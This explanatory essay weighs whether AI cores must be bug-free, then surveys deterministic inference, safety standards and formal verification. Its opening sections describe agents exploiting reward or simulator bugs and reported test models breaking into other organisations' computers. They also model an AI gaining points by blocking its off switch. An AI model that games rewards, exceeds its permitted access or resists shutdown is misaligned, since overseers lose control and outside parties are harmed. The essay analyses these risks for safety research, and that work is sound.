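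But training is itself a search for weights that earn a high score, which is why reversing a sign in OpenAI's 2019 training code changed the model's behaviour so thoroughly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists exploiting a simulator bug as an example of an undesired solution that an agent can learn. The same problem arises when developers run an agent many times and keep the attempt that a faulty grader scores highest. The premise is therefore well supported for training and for repeated attempts, but less so for a single answer from a finished model.

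### Systems that find flaws in other software

Attackers deliberately look for bugs that ordinary users would find only by accident. Russell and colleagues expected that developers might have to defend against attacks from "within" an AI system as well as from outside. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes the usual distinction, assigning unintended failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, but an agent that breaks through a barrier to finish its assigned task involves both.

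Suppose the software around an agent contains 100 exploitable flaws, and the agent has an independent 1% chance of finding each one. It then has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If engineers repair 90, that chance falls to just under 10%. But if the next version of the agent has a 10% chance of finding each remaining flaw, its chance of finding at least one rises to 65%. Developers can therefore remove most of the flaws and still lose all the benefit when the agent improves.

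A critic could reply that an AI able to exploit a flaw won't necessarily do so. Yudkowsky called inferring action from ability the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", after an imaginary argument that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could make them. Predicting what an AI will do requires evidence about its motives as well as its abilities. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic provided some evidence about behaviour when both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An AI need not be hostile to do this. If training rewards it for finishing tasks, it may learn to get around whatever is in the way, including a safety barrier.

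Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Russell and colleagues weren't sure whether AI would make security harder or easier overall, but they thought defenders had the advantage from the viewpoint of cryptography. If they are right, software without exploitable flaws becomes a more realistic goal, and the reason for wanting it stays the same.

### Faults that block their own repair

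A company can repair a bug in a word processor's spelling checker by sending out an update, but a bug in the update system may prevent the repair from arriving. The AI core contains several components whose bugs could similarly interfere with repairs, such as the code that records what the AI does and the code that shuts it down.

Soares and Fallenstein worried that a system might interfere with these components itself. Engineers can correct a modern AI system by shutting it down and changing its code, but a superintelligent one could acquire new hardware or alter its software first. It might have an incentive to do so, because most goals are harder to achieve once the system has been switched off or given different ones. They therefore wanted AI to be "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction even when it could resist. *Creating Friendly AI* similarly holds that special safeguards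 become necessary once an AI can resist changes to its highest goals.

A small numerical error could defeat a safeguard meant to stop an AI from resisting shutdown. Suppose a program assigns 10 points to finishing its task and none to being shut down. It can then gain up to 10 points by blocking its off switch. Its designers could try to remove this incentive by also assigning 10 points to shutdown. If a bug changed that number to 9, the program would gain a point by blocking the switch, and if a bug changed it to 11, the program would gain a point by causing its own shutdown. Soares and Fallenstein regard utility indifference, a method based on this idea, as only a partial solution. Designers could add a margin for error by making the switch difficult to tamper with. If tampering lowered the program's score by two points, an error of one point would no longer matter.

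The obvious objection is that engineers can correct today's systems from outside by cutting the power or restoring an earlier version, and a bug in the model's own code usually can't stop them. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021), a paper on artificial superintelligence, likewise warns against relying on safety measures inside code that the system can modify. But engineers have to notice a problem before they can correct it. OpenAI's researchers could have stopped the 2019 training run with the reversed sign, but they were asleep. Outside correction also depends on the alarms, records and off switch working, so developers still need a small set of components they can trust.

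### Failures without a second attempt

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people may have several attempts at controlling weaker systems but only one at controlling a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human survival is at stake.

Yampolskiy's claim is wrong if taken literally. A system with a 1% chance of killing everyone is much safer than one with a 10% chance, even though in either case people will survive or they won't. But he is right that a plan to learn from failures is worthless if nobody survives the first one. Low risks also accumulate if developers build many such systems.

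It is less certain that AI could cause a failure of this kind. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a book that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, reviewed the book and concluded that their case relies on too many contingencies. Smaller disasters might also come first and give people time to react. Russell and colleagues answer the first doubt by comparing safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though most houses never burn down. The comparison justifies a modest investment, but not necessarily the cost of removing every bug. Smaller disasters help only if people learn from them about the fault that would later cause a large one.

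### Three readings of "free of bugs"

The demand for AI free of bugs could mean that a system should have no bugs anywhere, no bugs in its core, or no bugs that can cause a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent calculates doses and orders medicines for a hospital. A bug that misspells nurses' names in emails would violate only the first standard. A bug in the core may be just as harmless, for example if it records events in the wrong time zone. But a bug outside the core, in a routine that converts micrograms to milligrams, could give many patients a thousand times the right dose.

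The premises about searches and flaws in other software support the broadest demand, which is to remove every bug, because a capable system may find a dangerous use for one that looked harmless. The premise about correction supports a demand for a bug-free core. The premise about second attempts supports removing only the bugs that could cause a catastrophe. How reasonable the demand is depends on which version developers adopt.

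### Perfection and "good enough"

Experience suggests that nobody can remove every bug. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram argues that bugs occur even in very simple programs, and that there is a trade-off between how effectively a program computes and how prone it is to bugs. A former engineer at the dating site OkCupid writes in the magazine Logic that programmers can only write tests for failures they have thought of, and that errors tend to occur elsewhere. OkCupid had eight engineers maintaining its code and did little testing because writing tests took time away from new features.

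OkCupid could accept this because its failures were rarely serious. NASA took much more care with the software for the Apollo Moon missions. It hired an engineer named Norton to look for anything wrong or inconsistent in the code, and he worked to make it as close to perfect as he could. But he told Smithsonian Magazine, "We fully realized we could not guarantee perfection."

Given this objection, the demand for no bugs anywhere is defensible only as an ideal. A core without bugs is more realistic, but only for some parts of the core. An off switch may need just a few hundred lines of code and have an exact specification. But the core also includes the trained network, which has at best a partial specification, so no developer using current methods can promise that the whole core is free of bugs.

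Developers don't have to find every bug to promise that no bug can cause a catastrophe. The hospital could use a separate device that refuses any dose above a safe maximum. An error in the agent's conversion routine would then delay treatment but wouldn't cause an overdose. This safeguard only works for dangers that somebody has thought of and can express as a limit. Without such a limit, the developers would have to know in advance which bugs are dangerous, which is hard to judge from a bug's size.

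### Layers of protection

Engineers often protect people from faulty components by adding safeguards. If three independent safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions, only one dangerous action in a million gets past all of them. A single safeguard would need a miss rate 10,000 times lower to do as well. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* argues more generally that with overlapping measures, people don't have to assume that every measure works perfectly, though they do have to decide how much protection is enough.

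Adding safeguards is usually cheaper than perfecting one component, but safeguards, like separately written programs, may share a weakness. Bellovin (2016) describes a large power blackout in which the main alarm server failed and a backup took over as designed. The alarm program then moved its data to the backup, which crashed too. Bellovin also warns that features added for robustness make a system more complex and can cause new failures. The Space Shuttle had four identical computers in case of hardware faults and a fifth that ran different code.

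Layered safeguards are also weaker against a system that can keep trying. If an agent makes 100,000 independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of getting through, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The safeguards must therefore include a way to notice failed attempts and stop the agent.

With layered safeguards, developers don't need to remove every bug from every component. But a fault in a shared component, such as the operating system, could disable all three safeguards at once, which is a good reason to remove bugs from the parts of the core that every safeguard depends on. Layers also help developers prevent catastrophic bugs, because a bug can do much less damage when something else reliably catches its effects.

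### The cost of delay

Removing bugs takes time, and a less careful competitor may use that time to get ahead. Suppose a careful developer could release a system now with a 10% chance of disaster, or wait a year and reduce the chance to 5%. A careless rival's system would have a 30% chance. If the delay gives the rival a probability *q* of finishing first, the overall risk is

0.05(1 − *q*) + 0.30*q*.

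This is less than 10% only if *q* is below 20%. On these figures, the developer should wait if the rival is unlikely to catch up, and otherwise release the system now.

The calculation assumes that whoever finishes first determines what happens afterwards. If the careful developer releases its system now and the rival releases a dangerous one a year later, finishing first may achieve nothing. The objection also gives developers an incentive to overestimate their own care and their rivals' speed.

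Soares and Fallenstein's response was to have researchers work on the theory before anyone needed it, because they feared that developers would build powerful AI before they had the tools to use it safely. This doesn't help a company that must decide today whether to postpone a release, but it suggests that some of the work need not cause much delay. Researchers can check an operating system or an off switch for bugs while others develop the next model, and they can share the result with competitors, including careless ones. The delay objection is therefore strongest against removing every bug from the whole system, and weaker against removing bugs from reusable parts of the core or limiting how much damage a system can do, unless those limits make the system much less useful.

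### Correct code with the wrong goal

Software without bugs can still do something terrible. Russell and colleagues repeat the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system that looks for a cure for cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments. In both cases, the machine correctly carries out instructions from people who left something out.

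A good result requires both a suitable goal and a system that pursues it faithfully. If the chance of a suitable goal is 50% and the chance of faithful pursuit is 90%, the chance of having both is 45%, assuming the two are independent. Removing every bug would raise this to 50%. Improving the chance of a suitable goal to 60% instead would raise it to 54%. Developers who are unsure about their goals may therefore gain more by improving them than by removing the last few bugs.

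Removing bugs might make matters worse, because a system that reliably pursues a bad goal can do more damage than one that keeps breaking down. This objection limits all three readings of the demand, since none of them protects people from a bad goal that the system carries out correctly. It also strengthens the case for removing bugs from the means of correction, such as the shutdown mechanism, because developers who have chosen the wrong goal will need those means to work.

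### Whether safety measures only postpone failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures may be harmful even when they work as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so giving it to her would be irresponsible.

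Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen eventually.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI is expected to have at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists for aircraft maintenance, which don't obviously make the instruments or the aircraft more dangerous over time. Removing bugs from AI could well make it more dangerous over time, because people tend to give more power to systems that work reliably.

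The first premise is doubtful, because a risk that never reaches zero doesn't have to lead to failure if it falls fast enough. If the chance of failure is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly while AI becomes more powerful, because safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, and each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. They compare it to hitting a smaller and smaller part of a dartboard, whereas causing damage doesn't take such precision. Even if safety kept pace on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. Formal verification partly addresses the growing difficulty, because a proof covers every case in its scope at once, but fallible people still have to write the specification.

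A more basic problem is that the argument focuses on the first failure. Suppose AI can cause one unit of damage in its first year, two in its second, and so on. If the chance of failure is 50% a year, the first failure will on average come in year two and cause two units of damage. If a safety measure reduces the chance to 10%, the first failure will on average come in year ten and cause ten units. But if people survive each failure and carry on, the expected total over 20 years is 105 units without the safety measure and 21 with it.

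Cappelen and colleagues recognise this problem. They describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first attack to succeed is far worse, yet it is plainly the right thing to do. They reply that the later disasters are less certain with AI, and that a small early one might lead people to prevent them. Early disasters do sometimes have this effect, but allowing one to happen means accepting definite deaths for an uncertain benefit.

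They also accept that some measures both prevent a fall and soften it. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber hold on, and she could grab them to slow herself if she slipped. Similarly, a reliable off switch can stop a failure early and limit the damage from one that has started. The objection is therefore weakest when the demand for a core without bugs covers the means of correction. A general effort to remove bugs everywhere is more like chalk, because it makes a system seem ready for more power without reducing the harm it could do. For bugs that could cause a catastrophe, the effect on safety depends on the method. Limits on what a system can do reduce the damage from bugs that nobody has found. If developers instead look for dangerous bugs one at a time and miss a few, they may only postpone the failure until the system is more powerful.

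## Engineering for repeatable behaviour

Engineers who suspect a bug in an AI core usually start by trying to reproduce it. With a language model, this can fail even with the same prompt at temperature zero, because the server may round its sums differently each time. Engineers now know how to prevent this, and the overhead of doing so became much lower in 2026. They also have older rules for writing software that never takes too long or runs out of memory.

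### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent, as in 3.45 × 10<sup>3</sup>. When a computer adds two numbers of very different sizes, it drops the last digits of the smaller one, and sometimes all of them. Thinking Machines gives the example of (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup>, which a computer works out as 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes to 0.1. In another example, a program added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

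Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it loses each 4 to rounding and gets 1,000. If one part of the chip adds the first two numbers while another part adds the last two, the partial sums are 1,000 and 8. Their total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The true sum is 1,012, so the second method is more accurate here, and it can also be faster because the two parts work at once.

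A server chooses how to add up a request's numbers according to the batch size, the number of requests it processes together. In a large batch, each core can take a different request and do all of that request's additions. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits one request's sum among several cores and then combines their partial sums. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

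Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying the same row of numbers by the same matrix twice, once alone and once as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. With inputs between −1,000 and 1,000, the two results differed by as much as 1,669. The differences inside a working language model are normally far smaller, and most change nothing. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference determines which the software picks. The model then continues from that token, so the rest of the answer can be quite different. In the test with 1,000 identical questions about Richard Feynman, the most common of the 80 answers appeared only 78 times.

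The order in which a chip adds numbers is fixed for any given batch size and varies only because the batch size does. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, every result was identical to the last digit. Servers with ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips therefore have the same problem as those with graphics chips. Many engineers instead attribute the variation to concurrency, because a chip's cores run at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order. This would matter if each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, an operation known as an atomic add, but the calculation that produces a language model's answers usually contains no atomic adds. Concurrency better explains some variation in training, where one common routine does use them.

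### Adding in a fixed order

The remedy is to add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, which rescales a list to keep its values in a suitable range; matrix multiplication, which combines the inputs with the weights; and attention, which draws on the earlier tokens in the text.

Normalisation is the easiest operation to fix. The software always computes each request's sum on a single core, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle. The lost speed is tolerable because small batches finish quickly anyway. For matrix multiplication, engineers can divide up the work the same way for every batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, its version ran about 20% slower than the standard library, though the company had put little effort into optimising it.

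Attention is harder, because the text grows as the model writes and the server may process it in pieces. If the model has to look back over 1,000 tokens, the usual software divides them equally into as many parts as it needs to keep the cores busy, which might be four parts of 250 now and two parts of 500 later. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part, so with a size of 256 it always makes three parts of 256 and one of 232. It also has to store old and new tokens in one continuous layout, because a boundary between them would change how it groups the additions.

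### The cost in speed

With its standard settings, a server running the small model Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention routine reduced that to 42, about 60% longer than the original. vLLM and SGLang have since added similar modes. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode built on Thinking Machines' routines. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still calls its version a beta feature, suggests it for debugging, testing and reinforcement learning, and warns that it may reduce performance.

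*LLM-42* (2026) also reports that if a single request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the server has to use the slower routines for the whole batch. In one test, this cut the tokens produced per second by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates tokens with the fast routines, checks them with a fixed order of addition and redoes any that differ. *CoRun* (2026) proposes adding dummy entries to each batch so that it always has the same size. The server can then keep most of its fast routines, because the batch size they adjust to no longer varies.

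A server's answers can vary even when every routine adds in a fixed order, because the server may choose between routines according to the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that two routines can round the same sum differently. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang avoid this by using one conservative routine for each operation. Detent keeps the faster routines and analyses the program that chooses between them. It finds the few values through which the batch can affect the choice and fixes them before the server starts.

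On models with 30 and 70 billion weights, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes. Some of the worst results for those modes came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. In two tests where the researchers matched the load to what each server could handle, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent. On live requests, the typical response from the researchers' own adaptation of LLM-42 took 15–20% longer than Detent's, even when only 2% of requests had to be repeatable. The adaptation was slightly faster than Detent at processing a stock of long documents if no more than 20% of requests had to be repeatable.

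These are the developers' own measurements, and they depend on tuning. With settings chosen for a different kind of traffic, the server took up to 4.17 times as long as with the right ones. The guarantee also covers only one combination of model, hardware and settings, so a customer whose request goes to a server with a different number of chips may get a different answer. Still, if others can reproduce the results, speed will no longer be a good general reason for companies to accept answers that vary with the load.

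### When generation and training disagree

Rounding differences can also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, developers usually use one program, built for speed, to generate the model's answers and another to recalculate the tokens' probabilities and adjust the weights. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that the two programs may differ in precision, routines or order of addition. They can therefore assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical.

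Let *q* be the probability assigned to a token by the program that generated it, and *p* the probability assigned by the training program. The procedure assumes that *p* = *q*, meaning that the model is learning from its own answers (on-policy training). Small differences can compound over a long answer. If *p* were 0.1% higher than *q* for each of 1,000 tokens, the training program would assign the whole answer a probability 2.7 times as high as the generating program did (1.001<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 2.72). In practice, the differences go in both directions and partly cancel.

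*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes two harms of the mismatch. The training program adjusts the weights in a slightly wrong direction because it learns from answers sampled from a different set of probabilities. The weights that are best for the training program also aren't necessarily best for the program that users will rely on later.

A common correction, importance weighting, multiplies each token's influence on training by *p*/*q*. For example, a token with *q* = 0.50 and *p* = 0.55 counts 1.1 times as much. Developers usually cap the largest weights so that a few tokens don't dominate. This reduces the first harm but not the second. Developers can also use FP16, a 16-bit number format that rounds about eight times more finely than the usual BF16 but covers a smaller range. According to *FP8-RL* (2026), using FP16 for both generation and training substantially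 narrows the gap.

Batch invariance lets developers remove the numerical gap by having both programs use the same routines and add numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines compared three training runs on mathematical problems. Without any correction, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly both with importance weighting and with exact agreement. The KL divergence, a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes under importance weighting and was zero throughout under exact agreement.

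Xin and colleagues tested a training recipe that other researchers had already found to collapse. With standard software, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's success rate on mathematics competition problems fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With exact agreement, the reward reached 0.843 and the run stayed stable for all 600 steps, though it took 18% longer per token than the standard run. This is a much smaller slowdown than in an earlier project. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that exact agreement made training a small model 2.4 times slower in that project.

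Even when the two programs' arithmetic matches, their weights can differ. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this difference from numerical ones. To save time, developers often let the generating program continue with old weights while the training program works on new ones. The model then learns from answers that a slightly older version of itself produced.

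Engineers who debug an AI core one component at a time can miss this mismatch, because each program can work correctly by itself, within the rounding that its specification allows. The fault is the assumption that the two programs give the same probabilities, so engineers have to test them together to find it.

### Limits on time and memory

Engineers who write software for spacecraft, aircraft and cars have long wanted a different kind of predictability. They need to know that a program won't run out of memory and that it will respond in time, since an airbag controller's correct decision is useless if it comes a second late.

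Gerard Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, proposed ten rules for software on which lives or missions depend. Holzmann worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where programmers wrote most of their code in C. He thought existing guidelines, many with more than 100 rules, had little effect because programmers couldn't remember them and tools couldn't check them. He kept his own rules few and strict, and wanted tools to check compliance automatically.

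One rule requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit on the number of times it can repeat, and a tool must be able to confirm the limit without running the program. A program that searches a list, for example, has to stop and report an error after a set number of entries, even if a fault has joined the end of the list to its beginning. Loops that are supposed to run forever, such as the one that schedules a spacecraft's tasks, are exempt from the limit, but the tool must prove that they can't stop. Another rule forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions.

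With these limits, engineers can calculate a program's worst-case execution time, which is the longest it can take to run on particular hardware. If a loop repeats at most 200 times and each repetition takes at most 5 microseconds, the loop takes at most 1 millisecond. Without the limit of 200, engineers couldn't calculate this maximum. The time for one repetition can also be hard to establish, because a modern processor takes much longer to fetch data from main memory than from the cache, a small, fast store beside each core.

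Holzmann also banned programs from requesting memory after they have started up. The routines that allocate memory can take an unpredictable amount of time, and programmers make mistakes with them, such as forgetting to return memory or using it after returning it. If a program requests all its memory at the start and has no recursion, a tool can prove that the program will never need more memory than it has.

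Several other rules make the code easier to check. Holzmann limited functions to about 60 lines, so that each fits on a sheet of paper, and required an average of at least two checks per function for conditions that should never occur. He also discouraged settings that include or leave out parts of the code when programmers build the program. Ten such settings can produce 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 versions that engineers would have to test.

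Holzmann reported encouraging results from early use of the rules at JPL but published no figures for how many errors they had prevented. JPL later cited the rules in its coding standard for flight software. The reasoning behind them is persuasive even without figures, because the rules about loops and memory make certain failures impossible instead of relying on programmers to be careful.

A trained network meets some of these requirements easily. For a text of a given length, it does about the same amount of arithmetic to produce the next token, whether the answer is sensible or absurd. Engineers can therefore limit the time per token, and limit the total time by capping the number of tokens. But a model that always answers within two seconds may still give dangerous advice. The rules are more valuable for the parts of the AI core that people write by hand, such as the off switch or a monitor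 that has to stop a robot before it hits somebody.

### How safety standards treat AI

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with equipment whose correct operation protects people, such as the system that stops a press when a worker reaches into it. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, explains that engineers traditionally argue that a system is safe by proving that it operates deterministically and that everything it does is safe. Batch invariance helps only with proving determinism.

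IEC 61508, the main general safety standard, gives engineers little help with AI. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a German assessment from 2022, found "no usable information" on AI in the standard. The 2010 edition of its software part lists AI as a technique for correcting faults, but its editors are reviewing that entry. Some other safety standards forbid AI outright.

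International standards bodies responded in 2024 with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) divides AI components into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the component under existing safety standards. The code libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can belong here.
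- **Class II:** existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or Class III. One program can therefore contain components from different classes, and rigorous work on the arithmetic doesn't move the model into Class I.

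It also notes that people often describe AI outputs as unpredictable "although the algorithm itself is deterministic". Part of the difficulty is that training data replace a written specification, so engineers can't trace a behaviour to a specific requirement. In ordinary safety software, they try to keep safeguards from interfering with one another and test each one separately. But adding training examples to make a network better at recognising wheelchair users may also change how it responds to cyclists. The classification scheme therefore depends on more than whether the system gives the same output twice.

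When a system continues to learn while in use, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. In the report's example scheme, developers may use such systems only where the AI is separated from the safety functions and can't affect them. Everywhere else, learning has to finish before the system goes into service.

The technical report offers information, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, says the first part will cover AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions that constrain an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* says voting on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

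Some industries have their own documents. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a camera system failing to recognise an unusual obstacle. LDRA's *Mitigating AI/ML Risks in Safety-Critical Software* describes ISO/PAS 8800, a road-vehicle document specifically about AI. A 2026 draft amendment for railways is more cautious. The uses listed in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* include organising requirements, deciding which tests to run first and drafting documents, where AI helps the engineers who build a railway system but doesn't control a train.

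### Replay, audit and repeated mistakes

After an accident, investigators can replay a repeatable system's decision and change one circumstance at a time to find out which ones affected it. To do this, they need a record of the model, the hardware, the software version, the settings, the random seed and the entire input. If the system is an agent that reads web pages or queries a database, they also need a copy of what it retrieved, because the page or database may have changed since.

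An outside auditor can also rerun some of a company's requests to check that it used the model it claims. If the answers are supposed to match exactly, any difference is evidence that something has changed. Otherwise, the auditor has to decide how much difference is suspicious, and a dishonest company could hide small changes within that margin. The auditor needs the same kind of hardware and the same settings as the company, which limits who can run these checks.

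Xin and colleagues' results show why repeatability also makes comparisons fairer. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load and always had it choose the most probable token.

| Result | Standard settings | SGLang's deterministic mode | Detent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems where the load changed the text | 790 | 0 | 0 |
| Problems where the load changed the final answer | 33 | 0 | 0 |
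| Share of correct answers | 93.7–94.0% | 93.6% | 93.5–94.2% |

Detent's zeros cover only the two heavier loads, because the researchers tuned it differently for the lightest one. With the standard settings, the load alone moved the model's score by 0.3 percentage points. A developer who saw a gain of that size after changing the model might wrongly conclude that the change helped.

The same table shows that repeatable answers aren't more accurate. In the deterministic mode, the model got the same 84 problems wrong at every load. Detent adds numbers in a different order, so it produced different text for some problems, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Fixing the order of addition selects one of many possible roundings, and there is no reason to think that this one leads to better decisions.

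Repeatability can even hide a warning sign, because identical answers don't show where the model nearly chose differently. Developers can recover this information by turning random sampling back on and recording the seeds. An example in vLLM's instructions uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed. A tester can ask the same question with 50 different seeds, see how much the answers vary, and later replay any of them exactly.

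Repeating a test with different seeds still covers only one input, so testers also have to vary the wording to find out whether a small change would reverse a decision.

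## Proving conventional software correct

Much of an AI core is conventional software, such as the operating system, the compiler, the training code and the off switch. These programs can have exact specifications, so engineers can try to prove them correct. A few teams have done this for large and important programs, and almost all the bugs since found in them were in things the teams had assumed to be correct. The main obstacle to these proofs has been their cost, which language models may now be reducing.

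### A proof about one line of code

Binary search finds a target entry in a sorted list. The program keeps two positions, *lo* and *hi*, and the target must lie between them if it is in the list. It compares the target with the entry halfway between them, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. Searching a billion entries takes about 30 steps.

The line that finds the middle is *mid* = (*lo* + *hi*)/2, rounded down to a whole number. Its specification is that if 0 ≤ *lo* ≤ *hi*, then *lo* ≤ *mid* ≤ *hi*. The proof takes three steps:

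1. Because *lo* ≤ *hi*, adding *lo* to both sides gives 2*lo* ≤ *lo* + *hi*, and adding *hi* to both sides gives *lo* + *hi* ≤ 2*hi*.
2. Dividing everything by 2 gives *lo* ≤ (*lo* + *hi*)/2 ≤ *hi*.
3. Rounding down can't push the result above *hi*. It can't push it below *lo* either, because *lo* is itself a whole number.

This covers every possible pair of positions, but the line can still fail on a real computer. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which allows a maximum of 2<sup>31</sup> − 1 = 2,147,483,647. If *lo* is 1.5 billion and *hi* is 2 billion, their sum is 3.5 billion, which doesn't fit. The machine typically subtracts 2<sup>32</sup> and stores −794,967,296. Halving that gives −397,483,648, which isn't a position in any list, instead of the correct answer, 1.75 billion.

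Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported this bug in a program that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in a well-known textbook, where nobody noticed it for two decades. Bloch had made the same mistake in Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The bug affects only lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote his book but common at Google by 2006.

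One repair is *lo* + (*hi* − *lo*)/2. With the same numbers, *hi* − *lo* is 500 million, half of that is 250 million, and adding *lo* gives 1.75 billion. No step can overflow as long as 0 ≤ *lo* ≤ *hi*, because neither the difference nor the final sum can be larger than *hi*.

Every step of the original proof was valid, but its trusted base included the false assumption that computers add whole numbers as mathematicians do. Bloch's first fix for C programs had a similar flaw. It relied on the result of an overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

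Bloch concluded that programmers have to test a program even if they have proved it correct. Programmers can also include the machine's arithmetic in the proof. A tool that models 32-bit numbers would require them to show that *lo* + *hi* never exceeds 2,147,483,647. Because the sum can exceed that limit, the proof would fail at the faulty line. Programmers would still have to trust the compiler and the processor, but they would no longer have to assume that the sum never overflows.

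The specification has a weakness too, because a program that always sets *mid* equal to *lo* would satisfy it. The search would still give correct answers, but it would check the entries one at a time and could need a billion steps instead of 30. To rule this out, the specification would also have to require *mid* to be equally far from both ends, give or take one position.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every other program on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe what they believed was the first general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets a full specification. They made the proof manageable by keeping the kernel small. Drivers for devices such as disks run outside it as ordinary programs, so the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of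 assembly, the language closest to the processor's own instructions.

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification sets out what each request to the kernel does. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. The team proved that the executable specification never does anything the abstract one rules out, and then that the C code never does anything the executable specification rules out. Anything they prove about the abstract specification in the same logic therefore also holds for the code.

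Most of the work was proving invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every operation. For example, the kernel keeps some lists in which each entry points to the next one and back to the previous one. If entry A points forward to B, B must point back to A. Adding an entry briefly breaks this rule, so the team had to prove that the operation restores it and that nothing else in the kernel damages the list. They proved more than 150 invariants. If their assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash or enter an infinite loop, and no malformed request from another program can subvert it.

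Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into work specific to seL4. The proof is 200,000 lines long, which would fill about 3,500 printed pages according to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need only 6 person-years of proof. The whole project would then take about twice the effort that a standard estimate gives for developing such a kernel without any proof.

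Before the team began the proof about the C code, use of the kernel in several student projects and work to adapt it to another processor had revealed 16 defects. The proof revealed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that somebody had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. For example, one line of code checked for 0, but the hardware returns 255 to signal that no device needs attention. The proof linking the two specifications had already led to about 500 changes in them, roughly half of which related to bugs in the design.

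Changing verified code also takes a lot of work. A new request that combined several existing ones took one day to write and less than a week to prove. But a new way of replying to messages, which changed less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

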